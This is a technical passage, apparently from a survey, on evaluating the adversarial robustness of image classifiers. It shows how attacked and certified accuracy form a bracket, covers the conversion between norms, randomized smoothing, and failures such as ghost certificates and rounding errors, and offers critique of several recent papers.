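| MTL-IBP | 1,315 | 391 | 208 |

Each total covers several networks, 8 to 13 for the CIFAR-10 experiments. The 1,315 hours for MTL-IBP at 2/255 average about 131 hours per network, or 47 seconds per image. The whole search for good settings took 237 hours.

Verification takes longest where branch and bound most increases the share of images certified. For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255, linear relaxation alone certified 51.35 percent of the images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24 percent. At 8/255 it raised the share only from 34.64 to 35.44 percent, because the stronger IBP term used at the larger radius produces a network for which linear relaxation is nearly sufficient.

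Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total time at 2/255 fell to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR. Verifiers certify more images with a longer limit, but most of the networks that performed best under the longer limit also did so under the shorter one. Kaulen and colleagues recommend developing networks that fast methods can certify instead of spending ever more time on the last few images.

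## Comparing attacked and certified accuracy

Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy form a range that contains the true robust accuracy only if both are measured on the same system, against the same adversary, and on the same images. Many papers print the two numbers side by side, and readers may take them as such a range even when these conditions aren't met.

### When the two numbers form a bracket

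An evaluator has to keep four things fixed:

- the model, including any noise it adds at test time
- the perturbation set
- the test images, and the group of images that each percentage refers to
- the rule for counting abstentions

A smoothed classifier and its base classifier are different models. If an attack leaves the base classifier with 5 percent accuracy while the smoothed classifier has 40 percent certified accuracy, the two numbers don't contradict each other, but they also don't give upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of a single model. The number of votes also matters, because near a tie, a system that takes 20 votes can give a different answer from one that takes 100,000.

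An attack and a certificate can use different perturbation sets and still bracket the risk for a set T, as long as T contains the attacked set and the certified set contains T. Any error the attack finds is then an error in T, and any certificate also covers T. If the attacked set is larger than the certified set, attacked accuracy can fall below certified accuracy. For example, a model can have 60 percent certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 40 percent attacked accuracy at 8/255.

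If the evaluator attacks the whole test set but certifies only a random fifth of it, each number has its own sampling error. When the true gap is small, the certified accuracy can exceed the attacked accuracy by chance.

The rule for counting abstentions can change the result a great deal. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, mislabels 8 and abstains on 12. An attack turns 10 of the 80 correct answers into wrong ones and 15 into abstentions, and the evaluator certifies 50 images. If abstentions count as failures, attacked accuracy is 55 percent and the bracket runs from 50 to 55. If they count as harmless, 82 images avoid failure under attack and the bracket runs from 50 to 82. Either rule can make sense, depending on the application, but if a paper doesn't state its rule, the upper end of the bracket is uncertain by 27 points.

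### Converting between norms

Most smoothing certificates use the L2 norm, while most attacks on image classifiers use L∞. To cover all L∞ changes of up to ε in an input of d values, an L2 certificate needs a radius of ε√d, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) at ε = 8/255. An L2 certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers L∞ changes of only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255.

The L2 ball of radius 0.5 also contains changes that the L∞ adversary isn't allowed to make, such as shifting a single colour value by half its range. Neither set contains the other, so a certificate at L2 0.5 and an attack at L∞ 8/255 don't together bound the risk for either set from both sides.

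HyCAS, a defence for image classifiers, shows how much the conversion matters. It replaces ordinary network layers with layers that add random noise and limit how fast the outputs can change (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*). The table gives its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, along with the L∞ radius that each L2 radius covers.

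| L2 radius | L∞ radius covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 65.3% |
| 0.50 | 2.3/255 | 54.8% |
| 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 44.3% |
| 1.00 | 4.6/255 | 36.8% |
| 1.50 | 6.9/255 | 23.4% |
| 2.00 | 9.2/255 | 12.5% |

At the L2 radius of 1.74 that covers 8/255, certified accuracy must lie between 12.5 and 23.4 percent.

### L2 certificates beside L∞ attacks

Dhar and colleagues say HyCAS narrows the gap between provable and empirical robustness. In one experiment, they add its components one at a time to ordinary smoothing and report both certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.75 and accuracy under 20-step PGD at L∞ 8/255.

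| Variant | Certified | Under PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 32.4% | 57.5% | 25.1 |
| + layers with limited slope | 36.9% | 61.2% | 24.3 |
| + random projections | 40.2% | 64.8% | 24.6 |
| + frequency filtering | 42.3% | 66.7% | 24.4 |
| + internal noise (full HyCAS) | 44.3% | 70.1% | 25.8 |

Both scores rise by about 12 points, so the difference between them hardly changes and is slightly larger at the end than at the start. The certificate covers L∞ changes only up to 3.5/255, not the whole attacked set, so the two scores are not lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy. With a certificate that covers the attacked set, the difference for the full system would be between 47 and 58 points.

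Even that larger difference would probably be between the accuracies of two different networks, because Dhar and colleagues describe training with Gaussian noise added to the images for the certified results and adversarial training for the attacked results. They also certify only every fifth CIFAR-10 test image.

HyCAS has two certificates, each for a different classifier. One is the usual smoothing certificate for a majority vote over noisy inputs. The other is for a classifier that averages its scores over the network's internal noise. Each averaged score changes by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance, so if the top score leads the runner-up by Δ, no change to the image shorter than Δ/4 can alter the label. For each image, the pseudocode returns the larger of the two radii and the label from the corresponding classifier. This radius is not automatically valid for the combined system, because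 a small change to the image could make the other radius larger, and the other classifier may give a different label.

The attacked accuracy may also be too high. Dhar and colleagues hold the internal noise fixed while the attack runs, then draw new noise to test the altered image. An attack that averages over many draws, like those that broke earlier randomized defences, would be a harder test. It is also odd that, on four medical datasets, HyCAS has exactly the same accuracy and standard deviations under plain PGD as under the stronger Auto-PGD, since most of the competing defences lose accuracy under the stronger attack.

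Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the norms don't match and leave tighter L∞ certificates to future work. They also plot certified accuracy against radius and attacked accuracy against ε, and interpret the downward slopes as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Both curves would slope down for any model, because a larger ball contains every error in a smaller one.

### Correcting a mismatched comparison

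Sometimes a paper gives enough detail for a reader to correct the comparison. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to language models that classify network traffic as normal or as some kind of attack. An intruder can set only certain features of the traffic, such as port numbers and packet sizes, so the method adds noise only to those features. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 such features, and HIKARI-2021 has 25.

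Li sets the share of inputs that withstood an L∞ attack beside certified accuracy at the same numerical radius in L2.

| Dataset and radius | Withstood the attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIC, 0.05 | 91.4% | 67.5% |
| CIC, 0.15 | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| HIKARI, 0.05 | 98.4% | 81.7% |
| HIKARI, 0.15 | 100.0% | 70.0% |

Li calls this a consistency check and names two of its faults. The attack and certified results use different norms and different denominators. The attack results cover only inputs that the model originally classified correctly, while certified accuracy covers all inputs.

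The denominators can be corrected approximately by multiplying attacked accuracy by the share of unaltered inputs classified correctly. The certified figures match those for one language model on CIC and another on HIKARI, whose smoothed versions have shares of 79 and 88 percent. At a radius of 0.05, attacked accuracy over all inputs is therefore about 72 percent (0.79 × 91.4) on CIC and 87 percent on HIKARI.

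To correct the norm, we multiply 0.05 by √14 for CIC and by √25 for HIKARI, which gives required L2 certificate radii of 0.187 and 0.25. Li reports certified accuracy at exactly these radii.

| Dataset, radius 0.05 | As printed | Same denominator | Same denominator and norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | 67.5–91.4% | 67.5–72% | 55.0–72% |
| HIKARI | 81.7–98.4% | 81.7–87% | 65.0–87% |

Correcting only the denominators would make the certificates look almost tight, but correcting the norm as well widens the gap between attacked and certified accuracy to about 17 points on CIC and 22 on HIKARI. To cover attacks of radius 0.15, the L2 certificates would need radii of 0.56 on CIC and 0.75 on HIKARI. With σ = 0.25 and 200 votes, no certified radius can exceed about 0.46, so the certified accuracy against those attacks is zero.

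Li also used 20 votes per input in the attack test and 200 for certification. The attacks were transfer attacks, computed on a different kind of model, one built from decision trees. On HIKARI, the attack fooled the smoothed classifier on 1.6 percent of inputs at 0.05 and on none at 0.15, although every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.15. The attack therefore missed errors at 0.15, and the upper ends of these ranges are probably too high.

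### Both numbers for the same network

Melis and colleagues trained networks with AD-CERT, which combines interval bounds with a robust teacher, and these networks meet all the conditions for a bracket. The evaluation first checks whether the network classifies each test image correctly, then runs AutoAttack. If the attack fails, the evaluation applies interval bounds, two kinds of linear relaxation and finally branch and bound, with a limit of 400 seconds for branch and bound and 1,000 seconds overall. The possible outcomes for each image are misclassified before the attack, misclassified under attack, proved safe or undecided.

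The table compares these networks with their teachers, which have the same architecture but trained only against attacks.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | AD-CERT, attacked | AD-CERT, certified | Undecided | Teacher, attacked | Teacher, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02% | 98.97% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31% | 72.41% | about 0 |
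| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95% | 33.16% | about 0 |

For the certifiably trained networks, the true robust accuracy is known to within about three points or less. The certifiable *CTBENCH* network from the first section has a similar gap at 2/255. For the teachers, the bracket covers almost everything below the attacked accuracy. (The zeros are again based on only ten images per network.)

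On CIFAR-10, the gap between attacked and certified accuracy is narrower at radius 8/255 than at 2/255 because training gave the interval bound a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.01. The weight also controls the gap on Tiny ImageNet, where Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05. As they lowered the weight, clean and attacked accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

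Certifiable training doesn't guarantee a narrow gap between attacked and certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST, which copies a teacher's internal features, with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. The gaps were about three times as wide at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, but only slightly wider at 8/255.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | AD-CERT, certified–attacked | CC-DIST, certified–attacked |
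|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20–68.38% | 59.80–69.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60–36.46% | 34.55–35.69% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68–30.68% | 23.57–32.66% |

At 2/255, CC-DIST has higher attacked accuracy and AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy. Either network could be more robust, because AD-CERT's range from certified to attacked accuracy lies entirely inside CC-DIST's.

A comparison is conclusive when one network's certified accuracy exceeds the other's attacked accuracy. This happens on MNIST at 0.3, where the AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 93.98 percent and its teacher has an attacked accuracy of 93.83 percent. If the proofs are valid, the AD-CERT network is more robust than its teacher on this test set by at least 15 images in 10,000, and better attacks or verifiers could not reverse that result.

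Running the attack first saves time but removes a check on the proofs. The evaluation never runs the verifier on an image that the attack has broken, so it can't catch a faulty verifier that would certify that image as robust. Running both on every image, or at least on a sample, would give some chance of catching the fault.

### Why the best scores are further apart

The highest attacked and certified accuracies on record are much further apart than the attacked and certified accuracies of any single AD-CERT network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best model in RobustBench has 75.28 percent attacked accuracy, while AD-CERT has 35.84 percent certified accuracy and SortNet, the specialised architecture that leads at this radius, has 40.39 percent. RobustBench excludes models with random components, so it has no attacked accuracy for the leading smoothed classifiers.

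The 39.44 points between the RobustBench leader and AD-CERT break down as follows:

- 0.85 points are images on which the verifier couldn't settle the AD-CERT network.
- 5.30 points separate the attacked accuracy of that network from that of its teacher.
- 33.29 points separate the teacher from the RobustBench leader, which differs in size, training data and training method.

A perfect verifier could therefore raise the AD-CERT score by less than one point, so faster verifiers alone would barely help on this network. Most of the remaining difference comes from comparing a small seven-layer network with the best attack-trained model. The attacked accuracies are upper limits, so the second and third differences may not equal the differences in true robustness. Larger gains would require proofs that work for large attack-trained networks, or a way to train certifiable networks that are more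 robust.

### Missed errors and missed proofs

Within a valid bracket, the gap has two parts:

attacked − certified = (attacked − true) + (true − certified)

The first term on the right is the share of images with errors that the attack missed. The second is the share of images that are robust but for which the verifier found no proof. Calculating each term separately requires the true robust accuracy, which exact verification can determine for some small networks.

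Tjeng and colleagues determined whether the MNIST classifier was robust at ε = 0.1 on every test image. Before that, the gap between its attacked and certified accuracy was 1.71 percentage points. The attack had missed vulnerable images worth 0.27 points, and the earlier proofs had failed to certify robust images worth 1.44 points, about five sixths of the gap.

The two small digit classifiers that Wong and colleagues verified at the same radius let us isolate the attack's share of the gap. PGD missed errors on about 1.0 and 0.7 percent of the images. One percentage point is small compared with the 72-point gap for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255, but it would be large compared with the 0.85-point gap for the AD-CERT network at 8/255. When the gap is that narrow, we can't assume that the proofs account for most of it.

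For larger networks, an evaluator can only measure how much attacked and certified accuracy change as attacks and verifiers improve. In De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, branch and bound raised certified accuracy by 11.89 points without changing the weights, so at least that much of the earlier gap was due to missing proofs. Two years of work on attacks against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lowered its attacked accuracy by less than two points. These results suggest that missing proofs also make up most of the gap for attack-trained networks, but large networks may have errors that every known attack misses.

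### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

An attack on a smoothed classifier has to change the outcome of its vote over noisy copies of the image, because attacking the base classifier alone would test a different model. The votes have no useful gradient, so the attacker averages the gradient of the base classifier's loss over many noisy copies and uses that average to perturb the image.

Such an attack can't succeed against the smoothed classifier inside a valid certified radius. Beyond that radius, a successful attack puts an upper limit on how far the prediction holds. Cohen and colleagues tested this on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For correctly classified images with certified radius R, their attack found an error within 1.5R in 17 percent of cases and within 2R in 53 percent. The certified radius was therefore at least half of the true one for about half of these images.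 For the rest, the certificate may be much looser, or the attack may have missed an error within 2R.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, ran a similar test on a network that predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. This is a regression task, so the smoothed model averages the predictions over noisy copies of the image instead of taking a vote. A certificate guarantees that the average moves by no more than 10 degrees within an L2 radius. To get an upper estimate of the true radius, they searched for the largest radius at which PGD couldn't move the prediction by more than 10 degrees.

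On average, the radius from the attack was 3.41 times the certified one, and most ratios were between 2 and 5. Each ratio is a product:

attack radius / certified radius = (attack radius / true radius) × (true radius / certified radius)

If the certificate is valid, both factors are at least 1, so the ratio is only an upper bound on how loose the certificate is. A ratio of 3.4 could mean that the certificate covers less than a third of the true radius, or that it is exact and the attack missed much closer errors.

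The average ratio of 3.41 leaves out 18 of the 100 images, on which the attack hadn't succeeded at the search limit of 5.0. The average certified radius for the other 82 was 0.146. If the 18 had similar certified radii, their ratios would be at least 34, and the average over all 100 would be about 9 or more.

Some of the looseness certainly comes from the certificate. At the same noise level, σ = 0.5, Zhang and Frank also computed a certificate from the mean and variance of the noisy predictions alone, which gave an average radius of 0.059. Adding the length of the smoothed model's gradient raised it to 0.156. The model was the same both times, so the simpler certificate had missed well over half of the radius that the better one could guarantee. (The better one used a slightly lower confidence level, 95 percent instead of 97.5.)

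The attack succeeded inside the certified radius on two images, in one case at only 0.39 of the radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, and two failures in 100 are within the 5 percent that their confidence level allows. Their confidence intervals are also approximate, becoming exact only as the number of samples grows. An evaluator who never attacks certified inputs would miss such cases.

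### Noise that certifies well but defends poorly

The noise level that gives the largest certificates may not give the best defence. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the smoothed classifier with noise level σ = 1.0 labelled 44 percent of unaltered images correctly, so its attacked accuracy can't exceed 44 percent at any radius. The classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 49 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5, so it is the better defence against changes of that size on the tested images, whatever the attack.

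At a radius of 1.0, the order of the certified scores reverses, with 33 percent for σ = 1.0 and zero for σ = 0.25. The low-noise classifier scores zero because 100,000 votes are too few to certify that radius at σ = 0.25, and it may still withstand many changes of that size. A designer who picks σ by certified accuracy at a large radius could therefore give up clean accuracy, and with it accuracy under small attacks, for a proof of robustness without any actual gain in robustness at that radius.

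A deployed system may take far fewer votes than certification does, so an attacker may be able to make it abstain even inside the certified radius. More noise tends to make this easier by bringing the vote closer to a tie. An evaluator should therefore attack the system with the noise level and number of votes it will use in deployment.

### What an evaluation needs to state

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is the outcome for each test image: wrong from the start, broken by the attack, proved safe or undecided. Anyone can then recompute both accuracies, change the denominator or rerun a better tool on the undecided images alone. To interpret those outcomes, a reader also needs:

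- the exact model behind each number, with its training recipe, noise level and number of votes
- the norm and radius of both the attack and the certificate, converted where they differ
- the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them
- the treatment of abstentions and timeouts
- the attack's steps and restarts, and whether it averaged over the model's randomness
- the verifier's time limit and hardware, or the failure probability of each certificate
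- whether the evaluator attacked certified images, and how many of those attacks succeeded

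## Failures that neither score measures

Using attacked or certified accuracy to measure robustness assumes that the adversary stays inside a fixed perturbation set, that the correct label is the same throughout that set, and that an average over test images is an adequate summary. If any of these assumptions fails, narrowing the gap between the two scores doesn't help, because the true robust accuracy between them is no longer the right quantity to estimate.

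### Changes outside the perturbation set

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) showed that small rotations and shifts alone can significantly reduce a classifier's accuracy. The usual perturbation sets exclude nearly all of these changes. For example, moving a white handwritten digit one pixel to the right on a black background turns some black pixels white, so the L∞ distance is close to 1, more than three times the usual radius of 0.3. If 20 pixels flip completely, the L2 distance is about 4.5. A network could therefore have perfect certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.3 and still misclassify every shifted digit.

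A model can also withstand changes bounded in one norm but fail against changes bounded in another. Talluri used attacks in several norms on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all trained for L∞ robustness. On average, a model's mean accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points below its L∞ accuracy, and its accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points below. (The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but by these results that gap is 11.2.) The L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging. An L1 budget lets the adversary change a few colour values drastically, which is impossible under an L∞ limit of 8/255.

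The size of these drops depends on the radii, and no rule determines which L1 radius is equivalent to 8/255 in L∞. A larger L1 radius would make every model look worse. But results for the worst single norm understate the damage from an adversary who can choose the norm for each image, just as results for the best single attack understate the damage from several combined.

Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that always returns the same label would have scored higher, since no attack can change its answer.

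### Labels that change inside the set

Adversarial risk counts every change of predicted label within the perturbation set as an error, which is wrong if a permitted change turns the image into a picture of something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes to 100 handwritten digits. They asked people to label the altered images and counted a change as successful only if at least about 70 percent of those people agreed on a new label.

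| L∞ radius | New label, automated search | New label, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had 87 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4. On the altered images at that radius, its labels matched the human labels for only 60 percent of the automated changes and 12 percent of the manual ones. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer even after the correct answer had changed. Switching to the new correct label would have lowered its certified accuracy.

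Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks more robust to ordinary attacks disagreed with people more often on these images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had earlier reported that norm-robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

Finding a distance measure that solves the problem is as hard as classifying the images. If every image were closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label, one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

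The experiments used handwritten digits because networks can withstand large changes only on such simple images. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of 19, whereas the largest radius in the smoothing results above is 3. Smaller changes may also alter what a photograph shows, but at present this failure matters most for digits.

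### Classes that the average hides

An attacked accuracy of 81 percent could mean 90 percent on nine classes and zero on the tenth. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) looks for such differences in 22 RobustBench models. It starts from the GREAT Score, which, for each image, subtracts the model's confidence in the strongest rival class from its confidence in the correct class, replaces negative values with zero and multiplies by √(π/2), about 1.25. *GF-Score* then averages the results within each class instead of over all images.

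Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. The model with the highest attacked accuracy scored 0.283 on cats and 0.616 on automobiles. The pattern holds across many training methods, so Shah and colleagues attribute it to the images themselves, in which cats and dogs look alike.

Shah and colleagues call the score a certified lower bound on the L2 distance to an error, but it can't be one for each image and is better read as a measure of confidence. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large number doesn't change its labels, so the distances to an error stay the same. With the softmax confidences used for ImageNet, however, it would push the score towards 1.25 for every correctly labelled image, however fragile. Their calibration step rescales the outputs in this way, and it raised one ImageNet model's score from 0.280 to 0.575.

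Two ImageNet models scored 0.000 on their worst class. The score is positive whenever the label is right, so a class average of 0.000 means the model gets nearly every image in that class either wrong or right by only a negligible amount. Shah and colleagues describe this result as zero certified robustness, but ordinary accuracy for that class might have revealed the problem.

Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes, and they interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their table suggests a milder conclusion, because the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores also have the five highest scores on their weakest class. These models have the five lowest Gini coefficients, so their scores across classes are the most equal relative to the average.

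Neither overall score measures differences between classes. Benz and colleagues, cited by Shah and colleagues, found that accuracy under attack can vary by more than 30 points between classes. An evaluator can report attacked and certified accuracy for each class without running more tests, although with CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class, the margin of error is about three points.

### Planted weak points

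Some images within a class are also much more fragile than others. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, created fragile cases on purpose. Their audit works as follows:

1. Train a reference network and select the training images that seem closest to a decision boundary.
2. Replace each image's label with the wrong class that the reference network finds most likely. These relabelled images are the canaries.
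3. Train the defended network on the dataset with the canaries in it.
4. Take the canaries for which the network has learned the false label, and search the perturbation set for a change that restores the true one.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 500 canaries, 1 percent of the training images. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified examples. Ordinary attack success is the share of correctly classified test images whose classification an attack changed. The last column is the product of the two before it.

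| Defence | Ordinary attack success | False labels learned | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

The 91.10 percent figure does not estimate adversarial risk, which is an average over ordinary images with correct labels. Jung and Szyller chose the canaries to be fragile and gave them false labels. A recovery also changes the network's answer from wrong to right, so adversarial risk would have counted the canary as an error before the attack began. The audit does not measure worst-case risk either, because it tests only the canaries.

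The comparison also depends on which canaries are counted. The 91.10 percent refers to 307 of the 337 canaries whose false labels the network had learned. TRADES and plain adversarial training are about equal across all 500 canaries, but TRADES looks much more robust when only those 337 are counted.

Relabelling seems to account for part of the gap between canaries and ordinary images. When Jung and Szyller gave random false labels to random images and trained with TRADES, the attack still recovered 52.27 percent of the learned canaries, while its ordinary success rate was 38.78 percent. The canary figure is rough because the network had learned only 88 of them. A false label contradicts what the network learns from similar images, and a small change may be enough to undo it. The audit is therefore a better measure of how firmly a network has learned an exceptional label than of how often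 it will fail in use.

Certified radii were smaller at the canaries than on ordinary images. A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had a mean certified L2 radius of 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on canaries. For a network trained with CROWN-IBP, the mean L∞ radius fell from 0.0459 to 0.0090 (about 11.7/255 to 2.3/255). The attack recovered 26.92 percent of the learned canaries for the smoothed classifier and 31.71 percent for CROWN-IBP, but none within its certified radius, so the certificates held. Average certified accuracy would have hidden the weaknesses that the individual radii showed.

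### Certified but wrong

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable around an input, but the prediction may be wrong, and someone may already have altered the input. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input, like the one that inflates the average certified radius. The paper's classifier always gives the same class 75 percent of the vote, so with σ = 0.5 every input has a certified radius of 0.34.

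Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so it reveals this classifier's flaw. When the system is in use, however, nobody knows the correct label, and the certified radius doesn't indicate it.

A certificate can still show that an adversary hasn't changed the system's answer. Suppose the system receives a possibly altered image with certified radius r, and the adversary could only have changed it by less than r. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so it gets the same label. If the adversary could have made a larger change, the certificate doesn't rule out that the label changed.

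In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) used larger changes of this kind against smoothed ImageNet classifiers. Their attack, GhostCert, searches for an altered image that gets a wrong label and a large certified radius. One photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. After a change of L2 length 4, the classifier gave it a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. Spread evenly over the photograph, a change of that length would alter each colour value by only about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale.

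Both certificates can be true. Certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so the original and altered images must be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 apart, and they are 4 apart. Vo and colleagues say that the attack doesn't invalidate any certificate.

The experiments started from 100 correctly classified images for each model and noise level. Against an ensemble of three networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused an error on nearly every image, and an earlier method, Shadow Attack, did so on about 40 percent. When the target class was chosen in advance, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80 percent. Against DensePure, a defence that removes noise with a diffusion model, it succeeded on 30 to 100 percent, depending on how large a change it could make. The false predictions often had radii as large as those of the original images.

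Vo and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but their user study doesn't test that directly. Participants compared the images with those from Shadow Attack and found GhostCert's more natural in 58 to 74 percent of cases. The study shows that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous than Shadow Attack's, but a person might still notice them beside the original. Whether or not people notice the changes, a large certified radius is not reliable evidence that a prediction is correct.

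### Certificates that help an attacker

An attacker who knows the certified radii can skip the regions within them, where no error exists. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses this information to find smaller changes that cause errors. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, its median change had an L2 length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and it took about a quarter of the time. The two attacks had similar success rates, 91 and 92 percent of images.

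The difference on ImageNet looks larger, with medians of 1.14 and 2.05, but is harder to interpret. The new attack succeeded on 63 percent of the images and PGD on 82 percent, so the medians describe different sets of images, and the new attack may have failed on the harder ones.

The 2024 paper recommends keeping both certificates and vote shares confidential, since anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can calculate the radius. This would hinder an attacker who sees only the system's answers, but an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the certificates themselves. Most of the evaluations described so far assume the attacker has a copy. Evaluators can use the method as a better attack.

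### Proofs that rounding breaks

Rounding can make a certificate false, unlike the failures described so far, which leave the proofs valid. Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas the 64-bit format gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

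*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) then found violations for actual test inputs, which it says the earlier work had not done.

Rounding errors in the certifier's arithmetic can also make its results wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with two tiny weights that returns one label for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so even the smallest step across zero changes the label. Because of rounding, an existing certifier calculated that the network's outputs didn't depend on the input at all, which would make every prediction robust at any distance.

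Rounding matters little for ordinary networks at the radii people use. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that itself makes no rounding errors. It certifies an image if

margin > K × ε

where K is the most that the margin can change per unit of L2 distance. If the margin is 0.5, K is 1 and ε is 0.3, the image passes with 0.2 to spare, and a rounding error of a millionth in the network's outputs makes no difference. For ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

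The result changed when Murray maliciously set some of the weights to enlarge the rounding errors. The altered networks lost less than two points of accuracy, and the certifier couldn't detect the problem.

| Dataset | L2 radius | False certificates found, ordinary weights | False certificates found, malicious weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
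| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

As with any attack, these counts are lower bounds.

A malicious designer can give a network hidden behaviour that depends on the computing environment and that verifiers miss. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers with such behaviour. One had 98.11 percent accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested, including the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, missed the behaviour that depended on precision. The verifiers also missed the best-hidden behaviour that depended on the order of additions, although none of the eight environments they tried triggered it.

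Murray repairs the certificate by also calculating how far rounding could move the network's outputs anywhere in the ball, and requiring the margin to cover that movement. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. Certified accuracy fell only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. Szász and colleagues think that proofs for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a known precision and a fixed order of operations. An attack run on the deployed system avoids this difficulty, because any error it finds is real.

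### Do certificates create false security?

Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Words such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" suggest general protection, but a certificate covers only small changes in a stated norm. An attacker needs only one change that works, and can choose a rotation or a different norm. People who trust the label may neglect other safeguards.

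A certificate can be useful even when its protection is partial. A valid certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 rules out every successful change shorter than 0.5, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Attacked accuracy provides no such guarantee. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but they object that the way researchers present certificates is likely to make users complacent.

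Of these objections, only rounding can make a certificate false, and a certifier can fix this by accounting for it. Confidently certified errors and published radii are problems with how people use certificates. A tighter proof would not remove them, because even a perfect verifier would certify a stable wrong answer. The objections about rotations, other norms and changes of meaning concern the choice of perturbation set, so they apply equally to attacked accuracy measured on the same set.

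Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates give people a false sense of security, but their evidence is mainly how researchers describe certificates. A study of what engineers do after reading a certified accuracy would be better evidence. Researchers could already address much of the objection, with almost no extra work, by stating which changes a certificate doesn't cover.

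## Attacks, certificates and failure probabilities for language models

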